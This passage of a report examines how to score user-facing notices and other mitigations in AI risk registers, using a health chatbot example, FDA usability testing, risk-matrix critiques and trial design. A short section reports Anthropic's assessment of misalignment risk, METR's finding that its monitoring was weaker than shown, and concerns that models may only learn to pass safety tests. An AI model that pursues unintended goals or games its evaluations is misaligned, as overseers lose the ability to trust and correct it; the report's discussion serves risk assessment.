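A tenfold reduction is one likelihood band on the chatbot's scale and would lower the risk score from 16 to 12. The team lowered the likelihood by two bands, giving a line of small text more credit than a plant normally gives a trained operator with an alarm, a written procedure and yearly drills.

### Testing safety information on its users

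Industrial plants can choose and train their operators, but medical devices often go to people with no training. The UK regulator MHRA's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021) notes that even unskilled patients and carers must be able to use quite complex devices safely. Device makers therefore test whether ordinary users follow the instructions.

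FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is nonbinding guidance, describes how to do this. The agency revised it in August 2026, mainly to update definitions and documentation. Its core expectations did not change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

Before selling a device whose misuse could cause serious harm, the maker watches representative users carry out every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions. FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and treats patients and professionals as separate groups. The maker's own employees can rarely take part. Participants get no training if real users would get none. They have the label and instructions available, but nobody tells them to read either.

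Observers record what people do, because some participants make several errors without noticing any of them. If a warning covers a situation that is hard to stage, the maker tests whether people understand it by asking open, neutral questions. Interviews follow the observation and can't replace it.

If participants make serious errors, FDA says that improving the label and declaring the problem solved is "not acceptable unless you provide additional test data" showing that the new label reduces the risk enough. The chatbot's team relied on its footer without such data. To meet FDA's standard, the team would have to show a realistic wrong dose to at least 15 parents and 15 clinic staff, with the footer in its usual place, and see who acted on the dose.

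Passing the test would still not justify a specific risk-reduction credit. Even if all 15 parents caught the wrong dose, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. The FDA uses these tests to find design faults and considers the probability of user errors very difficult to determine. A pass would be a reason to keep the notice, but the team would need to test many more people to support a claim that it reduces risk tenfold.

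The international standard for this work, IEC 62366-1, also covers safety information and a final evaluation of the design. It does not require makers to reduce the risks of "abnormal use", such as deliberate disregard of safety information. But abnormal use includes only deliberate acts that the maker could not reasonably do more to control through the interface, so it does not cover everyone who ignores a chatbot's footer. A parent who never noticed the footer has not deliberately disregarded it, and a team that could add a button for calling a pharmacist could reasonably do more.

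### Where the comparison breaks down

Accidents at plants are rare, and their causes are fairly well defined. Beedle's two initiating events together happen about once every three years, and engineers know how each one leads to a burst vessel. The chatbot gives 400 wrong answers in every 10,000 consultations, and they can be wrong in many ways.

LOPA also works poorly when people are involved at every stage. Beedle says it may be the wrong tool when human activity can both cause an accident and protect against it, as with crane lifts over live equipment. In slides, HSE (2016) describes LOPA as poorly suited to complex systems and says an operator's independence is hard to demonstrate. A chatbot's user asks the question, judges the answer and acts on it. So even a specific, well-designed warning should not be assigned the 0.1 figure used for chemical plants.

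Industrial plants run drills because real emergencies are too rare to show how well operators respond. A busy chatbot gives wrong answers often enough that its team can measure what users do with them, so the team has less need to rely on estimates from elsewhere.

Those measurements may not last, though. A new model changes the wording and length of a chatbot's answers, which can change how much people rely on them even if the screen looks the same, so the team would have to repeat its test. FDA expects less for some medical software updates. At a town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff gave the example of a maker that improves the algorithm in its lesion-detection software but leaves the user interface alone. FDA expects only a short justification and summary in that case, without a new user test.

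LOPA can also be too strict for a chatbot's register. The nurse who stops 58% of the chatbot's errors has a failure probability of 0.42, which is too high to earn credit under the plant rule. Ignoring such a safeguard may be sensible when the accident is a fatal fire and every estimate is rough, but Beedle warns that LOPA's conservative rules can overstate a risk and lead companies to spend heavily on reducing it. The chatbot's team should count the nurse if its tests confirm the 58%.

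## Scoring a mitigation whose effect is unmeasured

The health chatbot's team can measure how many errors its nurse stops. Few teams have a comparable figure for their notices, but they still have to enter a score. Even a 21% cut in over-reliance, one of the more encouraging results for a one-line reminder, would leave the chatbot's score at 16. Until a team has good evidence of how a notice affects users' behaviour, it should score the risk as if the notice did nothing and record the notice's possible effect next to the score.

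### From an experiment to a likelihood band

Experiments report the share of wrong advice that people follow, but the register needs a number of harmful acts. The simplest conversion assumes that a notice has the same relative effect on the chatbot's users as it had on the participants:

harmful acts with notice = harmful acts without notice × (share followed with notice / share followed without notice).

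In Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment, the reminder to verify cut the share of wrong logic advice that people followed from 56% to 44%. Applying the same ratio to the chatbot's 200 harmful acts per 10,000 consultations gives 200 × 0.44 / 0.56, or about 157, which is still in likelihood band 4 (100 to 1,000). The reminder would have to cut harmful acts by at least half to move the risk to a lower band.

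Another way to convert the result is to subtract percentage points. The reminder lowered the share of wrong answers that people followed by 12 points, and taking 12 points off the chatbot's 50% leaves 38%, or 152 harmful acts. Applying the change in the odds gives 153. All three methods give similar results here because the chatbot's 50% is close to the experiment's 56%. The results differ more for a chatbot whose users follow only 10% of 400 wrong answers, causing 40 harmful acts. The relative method lowers that to about 31 and the odds method to about 26, while subtracting 12 points gives a negative number. A team should record which method it used, and be wary of experiments in which people relied on the AI much more or much less than the team's own users do.

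The experiment also has a wide margin of error, from a reduction in over-reliance of nearly half to a slight increase. For the chatbot, that range corresponds to roughly 110 to 210 harmful acts. The experiment is too small to show how well the reminder works, but if its results carry over to health advice, this register entry belongs in band 4 anywhere in that range.

Suppose the organisation runs a second chatbot, also with an impact score of 4 but with only 120 harmful acts per 10,000 consultations. The same reminder lowers the rate to about 94, which is in band 3. The last row of the table shows a much stronger measure at a third, riskier service.

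| Harmful acts before | After | Prevented | Likelihood band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 157 | 43 | 4, unchanged | 16, unchanged |
| 120 | 94 | 26 | 4 to 3 | 16 to 12 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 890 | 4, unchanged | 16, unchanged |

The reminder prevents more harm at the first chatbot than at the second, but only the second gets a lower score. The third service prevents 890 harmful acts, but its register shows no improvement.

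### What coarse scales hide

Each of the chatbot's bands covers a factor of ten. The reminder lowers the risk from 200 to 157, or from 2.30 to 2.20 in base-10 logarithms, which is about a tenth of a band. If an organisation had many risks spread evenly across band 4 on this logarithmic scale, the reminder would lower the score of about one in ten, those starting between 100 and 127. The credit would be about right when averaged over the whole register, but any single risk would get either no credit or a full band, which is far too much.

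The starting figure may be too uncertain to place the risk in a band. If the second chatbot's rate of 120 per 10,000 came from 24 harmful acts in a sample of 2,000 consultations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 77 to 179 per 10,000, so the risk may have been in band 3 before anyone added a reminder.

These are examples of a general problem with risk matrices, the grids that combine a likelihood rating with an impact rating. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed their mathematics and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One cause is "range compression", Cox's term for very different risks getting the same rating, as 1,000 and 110 harmful acts do here.

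A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's about fuel leaks, but the scales in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* produce the same error:

| | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 51% (likelihood 4) | £210,000 (impact 4) | 16 | £107,100 |
| Risk B | 49% (likelihood 3) | £990,000 (impact 4) | 12 | £485,100 |

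Risk B has the lower score but more than four times the expected loss. Cox shows that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Chatbot errors could easily follow that pattern, with many wrong answers about opening hours and a few about doses.

Cox also concludes that organisations cannot allocate money effectively among countermeasures on the basis of a matrix's categories. A team does something close to this when it picks the mitigation that lowers the score. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, lists re-scoring a risk to demonstrate that a control is effective among the standard uses of a matrix. But the team enters the new score itself, so the score can't demonstrate that the control is effective, though it can record a demonstration made elsewhere.

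Cox's results are mathematical and don't show how much worse matrices make organisations' decisions in practice. Bands are quick to use, and they stop people arguing over whether a risk is 150 or 160 when nobody knows. A bare "157" might also mislead a committee more than a "4" if the committee forgot that the 157 came from law-school admission questions.

The solution is to keep the band and put the estimate beside it. The chatbot's entry could read: "Band 4. Without the reminder, 200 harmful acts per 10,000; with it, 157 (range 110 to 210), if the result of an experiment on logic questions applies here." Readers can then see how far the risk is from the border of its band and what would change the estimate.

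Murray and colleagues (2025) also argue for using numbers in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out six steps for building a numerical model of how an AI system could lead to harm. They argue that numbers make it easier to find out where people disagree, and that a forecast worded with "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong, so people learn little from it. The team had this problem when it lowered the score from 4 to 2. The change implied a 95% reduction, but nobody had written down a figure that later data could contradict.

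*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the same researchers, applies their method to AI-enabled cyberattacks. They warn against using the resulting figures directly for decisions without further validation, partly because some of the estimates came from language models, a technique that is still experimental. A number borrowed from a different task needs the same caution, which is another reason to put it beside the band rather than use it to set the band.

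### Four scoring rules

Suppose the chatbot's team replaces its footer with the reminder to verify and has no data on its own users. The team could score the reminder in at least four ways.

One rule is to give a mitigation no credit until somebody shows that it has an effect. The best argument for this rule is that if the credit is too high, users who had no say in the score follow wrong advice, whereas if it is too low, the organisation spends money on a risk that was smaller than it thought. The rule also gives the team a reason to run a test. Its weakness is that "shows" needs a definition. If the definition is a statistically significant result, a useful notice in a small trial gets the same zero as a useless notice in a large one. People who read the register later may also take "no credit" to mean that the notice failed.

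An organisation could let any team claim a small risk reduction without data, capped at, say, 10%. Notices have had some effect in enough experiments that zero is probably too pessimistic on average. A cap treats all teams alike and limits the damage when the guess is wrong. But no evidence supports 10% in particular. The accuracy reminder on Facebook cut the sharing of misinformation by 2.6%, and the standard ChatGPT warning made no measurable difference to medical students.

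Small credits for separate notices also add up. A team that claimed a 10% reduction for each of seven notices would get from 200 harmful acts to about 96 (200 × 0.9⁷) and drop a band without measuring anything. At the second chatbot, two notices would be enough. The cap would have to cover all the notices on a risk together and apply to the number of harmful acts, because a cap of one band can allow a tenfold reduction on this scale, which is what a chemical plant allows for a trained operator with an alarm.

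The team can use a range from no effect to the best measured effect, which shows whether better evidence would matter. For the chatbot, the range is 157 to 200 harmful acts. Both ends are in band 4, so a test is unlikely to change the score. For the second chatbot, the range is 94 to 120, which crosses the border between two bands, so a test could settle whether the score is 12 or 16.

The best measured effect is hard to choose. Firefox's malware warning stopped 93% of visits, and a team that used it would get a range of 14 to 200, which is too wide to be much use. Even among similar notices, the largest of several uncertain results is usually partly luck. The team should choose the study for its similarity to the chatbot before looking at the size of the effect. The range also leaves out the possibility that a notice does harm. Someone who wants to launch will quote the lower end, so the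 organisation has to decide in advance which end to use. If it picks the cautious end, the score is the same as under the no-credit rule.

A register can have separate entries for "the notice is in place" and "the notice is shown to work". A team can then record that it has met a legal duty, and an auditor can check that claim, without either lowering the recorded risk. Many registers have only one column for both. However, these entries don't produce a number, so the team still needs another rule for the score. A column of ticks under "in place" may also look like progress to a busy manager.

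Even recording a mitigation as "in place" can be wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, describes how Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its rating for that type of risk when it disclosed the gap. A chatbot's team can avoid the simplest version of this mistake by checking that the notice appears on every screen, including the mobile app and any partner's website.

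Here is how the two chatbots would score under each rule, with the original team's approach for comparison:

| Rule | Chatbot at 200 | Chatbot at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No credit until an effect is shown | 200, score 16 | 120, score 16 |
| Credit capped at 10% | 180, score 16 | 108, score 16 |
| Range up to the best measured effect | 157 to 200, score 16 | 94 to 120, score 12 or 16 |
| Separate entries | In place: yes. Shown to work: no. Score 16 | In place: yes. Shown to work: no. Score 16 |
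| Two bands for the notice | 10 or fewer, score 8 | 10 or fewer, score 8 |

Every rule gives the first chatbot a score of 16, so none of them supports the team's 8. The rules also serve different purposes, so a register can combine three of them. The team records that the reminder is in place, scores the risk as if the reminder had no effect, and gives the range beside the score. Including the capped credit as well would add little beyond an invented number.

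### How close the evidence is to the deployment

Whether evidence counts as showing an effect should depend on how close it is to the chatbot's own users. The list below ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No data | The team thinks users will be more careful | None |
| Attitudes or intentions | Cards about AI's risks lowered people's trust in it | None, but a reason to test behaviour |
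| Behaviour in a laboratory | The reminder to verify, on logic questions | None in the score; sets the hopeful end of the range |
| Behaviour in a similar product | A randomised trial at another health chatbot | The cautious end of the measured effect, provisionally |
| Behaviour in this deployment | A randomised trial on the chatbot's own users | The cautious end in the score, with the central estimate beside it |

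Opinions, even from experts, should rank as the weakest evidence. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* accepts expert judgement as one way to estimate likelihood, along with historical data, analysis of the model and experiments with users before launch. Expert judgement is sensible for a first estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong, but it is much weaker support for a claim about how a warning changes thousands of people's behaviour.

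A warning gets no credit for changing attitudes, because people can trust a system less and still rely on it just as much. Behaviour measured in a laboratory is better evidence, but three differences between the laboratory and a real service can change the result.

First, the reminder worked better on logic questions than on estimates of what was in a jar, so its effect may differ again on another task, such as a question about a child's fever.

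Study participants also differ from real users. A paid participant at a desk has more time to think than a parent with a sick child, and sees a far larger share of wrong answers.

Exposure matters most for regular users. If the reminder cuts over-reliance by 21% in a clinic worker's first month and the effect then halves every month, the average cut over six months is about 7%, which would leave 186 of 200 harmful acts. Nobody has measured this rate of decline, and an infrequent user might show no decline at all. An experiment in which people see a notice four times can't distinguish between these cases.

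A range from zero to the laboratory result of 21%, treated as the optimistic end, is more honest than a single figure adjusted for the three differences. Taking a quarter off the effect for each difference would reduce 21% to about 9% (21 × 0.75³), but no study supplies the 0.75, and the result looks more precise than the original estimate.

A trial in a similar product can support a larger reduction. Suppose a third health chatbot tested the same reminder and found a 30% cut, with a 95% interval from 20% to 40%. The first chatbot's team could provisionally record a 20% cut, the low end of that interval, which takes its figure from 200 to 160. At the second chatbot, the same cut would take 120 to 96 and lower the band, so that team should run its own test before relying on the lower score. The products must be similar in what users are deciding. Facebook's accuracy reminders and Chrome's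 security warnings changed behaviour in real products, but their users were making different decisions, so for a health chatbot that evidence is no closer than a good laboratory study.

A team can lower a band once it has run its own trial. If a redesigned warning cut the first chatbot's harmful acts by 60%, with an interval from 52% to 67%, the cautious end, 52%, would leave 96 acts, and the score would fall to 12. The original drop to band 2 would be justified only if the cautious end were at least 95%.

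The ladder ranks evidence by closeness, which isn't the same as quality. If a team changed the model when it added a notice, its own before-and-after logs may be weaker evidence than a careful laboratory experiment. Credit for a notice also needs an expiry date, because a new model or a new group of users can suddenly change the notice's effect. The toolkit tells teams to keep reassessing their treatments, which may need changing "as their efficacy decreases".

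### When the risk is low for another reason

A low residual score can be right even if the listed mitigations did little to lower the risk. A recent dispute about much larger risks shows why the reason for the score matters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that its models cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It puts this risk at "low", up from "very low" in February. It makes separate claims about what the models can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how likely the company's safeguards are to prevent the harm. These claims are graded in words, so harm from some kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", while harm from another kind is only "somewhat likely" to be.

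The evaluation group METR then checked the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

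This was an expert judgement, not a measurement of how much each factor contributed. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The two sides agree on the score but not on the reason for it, and the reason determines how long the score will stay accurate. If safeguards keep a risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if limited capabilities keep it low, the next model could raise it. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the different risk of AI automating AI research, illustrates how soon this can matter. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's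 early warning threshold.

The health chatbot's team could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it adds the footer and a better model in the same month, and wrong answers fall from 400 to 40. Users still follow half of them, so harmful acts fall from 200 to 20, which is band 3 and a score of 12. If the team credits the footer for the drop in the register, a manager who expects the footer to hold the score at 12 might later switch to a cheaper model that gives 400 wrong answers again, and harmful acts would return to 200.

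The team can prevent this by recording the two parts of the risk separately:

harmful acts = wrong answers × share of wrong answers that users follow.

Here the share stayed at 50%, so the new model gets all the credit and the footer gets none. When both parts change, the team can still work out what each contributed if it has measured both.

### Objections to withholding credit

A credit of zero is also an estimate, and it is probably too low for many notices. If the team thinks the reminder is equally likely to do nothing or to cut harmful acts by 21%, its best guess is about 179 harmful acts, not 200. It should use that figure to decide whether adding a reminder is worth an hour's work. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is different, because the possible errors are so unequal. On this evidence, a credit of zero overstates the risk by at most 43 harmful acts, while the team's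 entry of 10 or fewer understates it by at least 147.

The opposite default is already in use. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) presents a model for choosing mitigations for medical AI. It defines a mitigation as something that changes a risk's value from *q* to *q*′, where

*q*′ = *q* − *ε*, with *ε* > 0.

Because *ε* must be greater than zero, the model can't represent a mitigation that does nothing. This is convenient for choosing among measures known to work, and the model does allow a mitigation to create new risks for a later phase. But a team that entered an untested notice would be assuming that the notice works, which is what it needed to find out. Later evidence could correct a score of zero, but the model has no way to record that the notice had no effect.

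A harder objection to answer is that singling out notices may be unfair, since other AI mitigations are often unmeasured too. Saeri and colleagues' catalogue has 127 entries on testing and auditing and 44 on disclosing risks, and it doesn't rate the effectiveness of either group. For the largest risks, measurement may not be possible yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests.

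The same rule should apply to every mitigation, so an untested filter or reviewer should get no more credit than an untested notice. In a chatbot's register, though, some mitigations are easier to measure than others. If the developers restrict the chatbot to approved leaflets, they can put the same 1,000 questions to the restricted and unrestricted versions and count the wrong answers in an afternoon, without involving any users. To measure a notice, they have to observe what people do. A strict rule will therefore favour changes to the system over messages to users, partly because system changes are easier to test. Because of this bias, the team should test a promising notice instead of giving up on it.

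If every untested mitigation gets zero credit, the residual scores in a new register will equal the inherent ones. Managers may complain that the register no longer helps them set priorities, but they can still use the ranges beside the scores. A risk that might fall from 120 to 94 if a reminder works is a better candidate for a cheap test than one that will stay in band 4 whether or not the reminder works.

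Teams might also stop adding notices that don't lower any score. This is plausible because people respond to what an organisation rewards, but it needs evidence. A register can make this less likely by listing a legally required AI disclosure under the risk of breaking transparency law, where removing it would raise the score. The team can also report how many harmful acts a notice might prevent. At a million consultations a year, the chatbot would cause 20,000 harmful acts, and a notice that worked only as well as Facebook's accuracy reminder would prevent about 520 of them. That easily justifies adding a line of text, even though it lowers the risk by only about a hundredth of a band.

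The last objection is that notices can lead people to reject good advice, in which case a credit of zero isn't cautious enough. In the jar task, near-complete adoption fell from 32% to 21% for bad advice and from 47% to 39% for good advice, though the drop for good advice could easily be chance. If both drops carried over to the health chatbot, and users would otherwise follow 7,680 of its 9,600 correct answers, the reminder would prevent about 69 harmful acts and lead users to ignore about 1,300 more correct answers, or about 19 for each harmful act prevented.

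This is a good trade only if following a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as ignoring a right one. That may well be true when the wrong answer would lead to an overdose of a child's medicine, but ignoring correct advice to see a doctor about chest pain could be fatal. The register therefore needs a second entry, "users ignore correct advice", because a notice can raise that risk while lowering the risk in the first entry.

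### Whether credit displaces better measures

A common argument against lowering a risk score because of a notice is that doing so gives false assurance. The lower score brings the risk within the organisation's limits, so nobody pays for the safer design that would have prevented more harm.

Crediting the reminder could increase harm if it makes a redesign less likely. Suppose a redesign would cut the chatbot's wrong answers from 400 to 100 per 10,000 consultations, and the reminder works as well as it did on logic questions. The reminder alone leaves 157 harmful acts, and the reminder with the redesign leaves about 39. If the credit made the organisation 10 percentage points less likely to pay for the redesign, we would expect about 12 more harmful acts. The credit could also reduce harm. If it led a team to add a reminder it would otherwise have left out, that would prevent 43 harmful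 acts without a redesign. The effect of the credit therefore depends on how often it leads to a new reminder and how often it stops a redesign.

Neither frequency is known. A lower score may displace other safeguards, since organisations use residual scores to decide which risks need more treatment, and a fall from 16 to 8 can take a risk off that list. But it would not displace a redesign that the organisation could never afford, or one that its engineers had planned regardless of the score. Anthropic's classifier gap shows that an organisation can believe in protection that isn't there, but not that the belief led anyone to postpone another safeguard.

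An organisation could look for displacement in its own records by checking how often teams cancelled or delayed design work after a notice lowered a score. A small experiment would be more convincing. Risk managers would read the same description of the health chatbot, with the score randomly set at 16 or 8, and say which measures they would fund. If those who saw 8 were no less likely to fund the redesign, the false-assurance argument would be much weaker.

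## Testing a notice in a deployed system

The health chatbot's team can measure the effect of its notice by showing volunteers a known wrong answer, with or without the notice, and counting how many act on the answer. About 110 volunteers are enough to detect a halving of harmful acts, the smallest effect that would move this risk down a likelihood band. Detecting smaller effects takes many more volunteers, and a single session can't show whether an effect lasts.

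### A test with volunteers

The team first chooses one harmful act and defines it so that two observers would agree on whether it happened. "Measures out more than the safe dose for the child in the scenario" is a good definition because the team can give parents an oral syringe and coloured water and watch how much they measure out. An online test that asks parents to type how many millilitres they would give is cheaper, but it measures only what they intend to do.

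The definition also has to cover partial cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes 115 potentially harmful recommendations that an AI made to clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators judged that the clinicians fully adopted 25, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48. The clinicians therefore followed 22% of the recommendations, or 58% if partial adoption counts. The team should decide whether it counts before seeing any results.

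Next, the team prepares the consultations. The chatbot's own past errors are the best source of wrong answers, because some errors are much easier to spot than others, and a test that used only obvious ones would make users look more careful than they are. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short health chats, five of which contained wrong advice. Only 11% thought the wrong heartburn advice was accurate, but 36% thought the wrong headache advice was.

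The answers should be fixed text rather than live output, because a model can change during a study. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, the researchers repeated their prompts on a later version of ChatGPT, which sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

Each volunteer then works through five consultations in random order, four with correct answers and one with a wrong answer. This error rate is far higher than the chatbot's real rate of one in 25, but few volunteers would sit through 25 consultations.

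A computer randomly assigns each person to see the notice throughout or not at all. Everything else stays the same, including any AI disclosure that the law requires. If the test uses a live chatbot, the chatbot must not receive the group assignments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never sent them to the server that ran the conversation. The team should also log whether the notice appeared on each screen, since people can remember notices they never saw.

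Finally, the team records whether people acted on the wrong answer, whether they checked it first, and whether they followed the correct answers. Volunteers need a realistic way to check, such as a medicine packet on the table or a pharmacist's number. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions, because people talking to a chatbot rarely just accept or reject one answer.

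A test needs to record more than the safer behaviour. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports the closest existing version of this test. In it, 32 people asked simulated voice assistants four questions about medicines. Every answer was harmful, and half ended with a disclaimer that the information was no alternative to a doctor's advice. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it.

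That is a large difference, but Bickmore and colleagues did not report whether the disclaimer reduced how many people would follow the harmful advice. The people in the 15 extra cases who chose a professional might otherwise have looked for more information, which was also safe. Each participant also heard assistants both with and without the disclaimer, which may have drawn attention to it. Assigning each person to one version avoids that problem but requires more people.

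### Consent and debriefing

The volunteers must make decisions about a fictional child. If the team planted wrong doses in real consultations with 350 parents in each group, and the notice worked as well as the reminder to verify, about 313 parents would act on a wrong dose. Consent would not make this acceptable. Parents could give proper consent only if they knew that the dose might be deliberately wrong, which would ruin the test, and a young child can't consent.

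Even fictional consultations carry some risk, because a parent might remember the wrong dose and use it later. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, used screenshots of chats that sometimes recommended too much treatment. The researchers chose screenshots partly to avoid giving this advice to people facing similar decisions. They obtained written consent, and afterwards answered participants' questions and told them which treatments fitted clinical guidelines.

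If the consent form said that some of the answers are wrong, it would warn both groups and could hide the notice's effect. The form can instead say that the cases are fictional, that nobody should use the answers for a real decision, and that the team will explain the full purpose at the end. A research ethics committee should review this plan because it withholds information from participants.

At the end, the team tells each volunteer which answer was wrong and what the correct dose is, then asks them to repeat the dose to confirm that they understood. People who leave early need the same information, so the software should show it when they exit.

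The method also works with professionals. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave each physician suggestions that were either error-free or deliberately flawed. Those given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

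### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends mainly on the size of the effect that the team wants to detect. Let *p*₀ be the share who act on the wrong answer without the notice and *p*₁ the share who do so with it. If each person sees one wrong answer, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

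The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a useless notice a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five.

The chatbot's users act on half of its wrong answers, so *p*₀ is 0.5. For a notice that halves this, *p*₁ is 0.25 and

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.1875) / 0.0625 ≈ 55.

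The same calculation for other effects gives:

| Effect of the notice | Share who act on the wrong answer | Harmful acts per 10,000 consultations | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% cut, as the team claimed | 2.5% | 10 | About 10 |
| 50% cut, enough to reach band 3 | 25% | 100 | 55 |
| 21% cut, as with the reminder to verify | 39.5% | 158 | About 350 |
| 2.6% cut, as with Facebook's accuracy reminder | 48.7% | 195 | About 23,000 |

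The formula is rough for groups as small as 10, but an effect large enough to change the chatbot's band is clearly cheap to test for. Denecke and Gabarron recruited their 115 participants in two days for 1,500 Swiss francs, so a team that claims a 95% reduction can't reasonably say that a test would cost too much.

Suppose the team tests 55 people per group and half of each group act on the wrong dose. The 95% confidence interval for the notice's effect would run from a drop of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 19. That excludes the 25-point drop needed to reach band 3, so the score stays at 16. Showing that the notice has no effect would take an equivalence test and many more people.

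A positive result from 55 people per group may not be enough to lower the score. If 50% of people act on the wrong dose without the notice and 25% do with it, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.5 to 42.5 percentage points. At the low end, 170 harmful acts would remain, which is still in band 4. The score can drop only if the whole interval lies above a 50% cut in harmful acts. To have an 80% chance of that, the team would need about 130 people per group if the notice's true effect is a 75% cut, and about 790 if it is a 60% cut.

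Showing each person several wrong answers reduces these numbers less than proportionally, because a careful person tends to be careful each time. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.3, showing four wrong answers to one person provides about as much information as showing one to each of two people.

The test must also be large enough to detect whether the notice makes people less likely to follow correct answers. If 80% of people follow correct answers without the notice, detecting a fall to 60% takes about 80 people per group, and detecting a fall to 70% takes about 290.

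### What one session misses

A test with volunteers is still laboratory evidence, so it can refute a claimed risk reduction but isn't enough on its own to justify a lower risk score. A few changes can make such a test more like real use.

To measure how the notice's effect changes as people get used to it, the team can let volunteers use a test version of the chatbot for 12 weeks. Each person should see only one planted error, because people who have learned about one will be warier. In each group of 165, 55 people could receive their wrong answer in week 1, 55 in week 4 and 55 in week 12. Bickmore and colleagues tested only first impressions, and some of their participants predicted that they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

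To test the effect of time pressure, the team can randomly give half of each group a short time limit. A notice that works only for people with time to spare will do little for someone in a hurry, such as a parent with a crying child at night.

People who volunteer for a test may differ from the chatbot's users. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 54% of respondents had never used a chatbot for medical advice. The health chatbot's team should recruit from the chatbot's own users and test parents and clinic staff separately. Clinic staff particularly need their own test, because Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices.

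A live trial reduces all three problems. The team randomly assigns real users to the existing screen or the new notice, and relies on the chatbot's own mistakes instead of planting errors. If 4% of answers are wrong, each group needs about 1,400 consultations to produce 55 wrong answers, and 8,750 to produce 350. A service with a million consultations a year handles enough for the larger trial within a week.

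Finding the wrong answers is harder. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, checking 2,800 takes about 93 hours. When the pharmacist finds a dangerous answer, the team has to call the user immediately, and it can ask on the same call what the user has already done. Some users won't respond, so the team should compare response rates between the groups. It should also count everyone it assigned to the notice, including those who left after reading it.

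If randomly assigning individual users is impractical, the team can stagger the rollout. Suppose 12 clinics use the chatbot, and three randomly chosen clinics get the notice each month. The team compares clinics that have the notice with clinics still waiting for it in the same month, so a model update affects both groups. After four months, the team can also see whether the effect has faded in the first three clinics. Because staff at one clinic tend to behave alike, this design needs more consultations than assigning individual users. It is also unsuitable for a notice that the law already requires.

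Logs are the cheapest way to keep monitoring the notice after the trial. They can record how often users open a source, press the button to call a pharmacist or correct an answer. If 12% of users open the source for a dose in the first month and 5% do so in the sixth, the notice may be losing its effect. Logs alone can't confirm this, because users may have learned the dose or started reading the packet instead.

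### Checking that the notice still appears

If a notice prevents half of harmful acts when it appears, but appears with only 60% of answers, 140 of the 200 harmful acts remain, compared with 100 if it appeared with every answer. The risk stays in band 4.

A fixed footer is easy to check automatically. A disclaimer the model writes into its answers is less dependable, because a model update can remove it without anyone deciding to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

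The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it doesn't describe chatbots in general at that time. Even that model included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers to questions about medication safety and drug interactions, where the health chatbot would most need one. The researchers sent their questions to the models through developer interfaces, so they did not count any footer that a consumer app might add.

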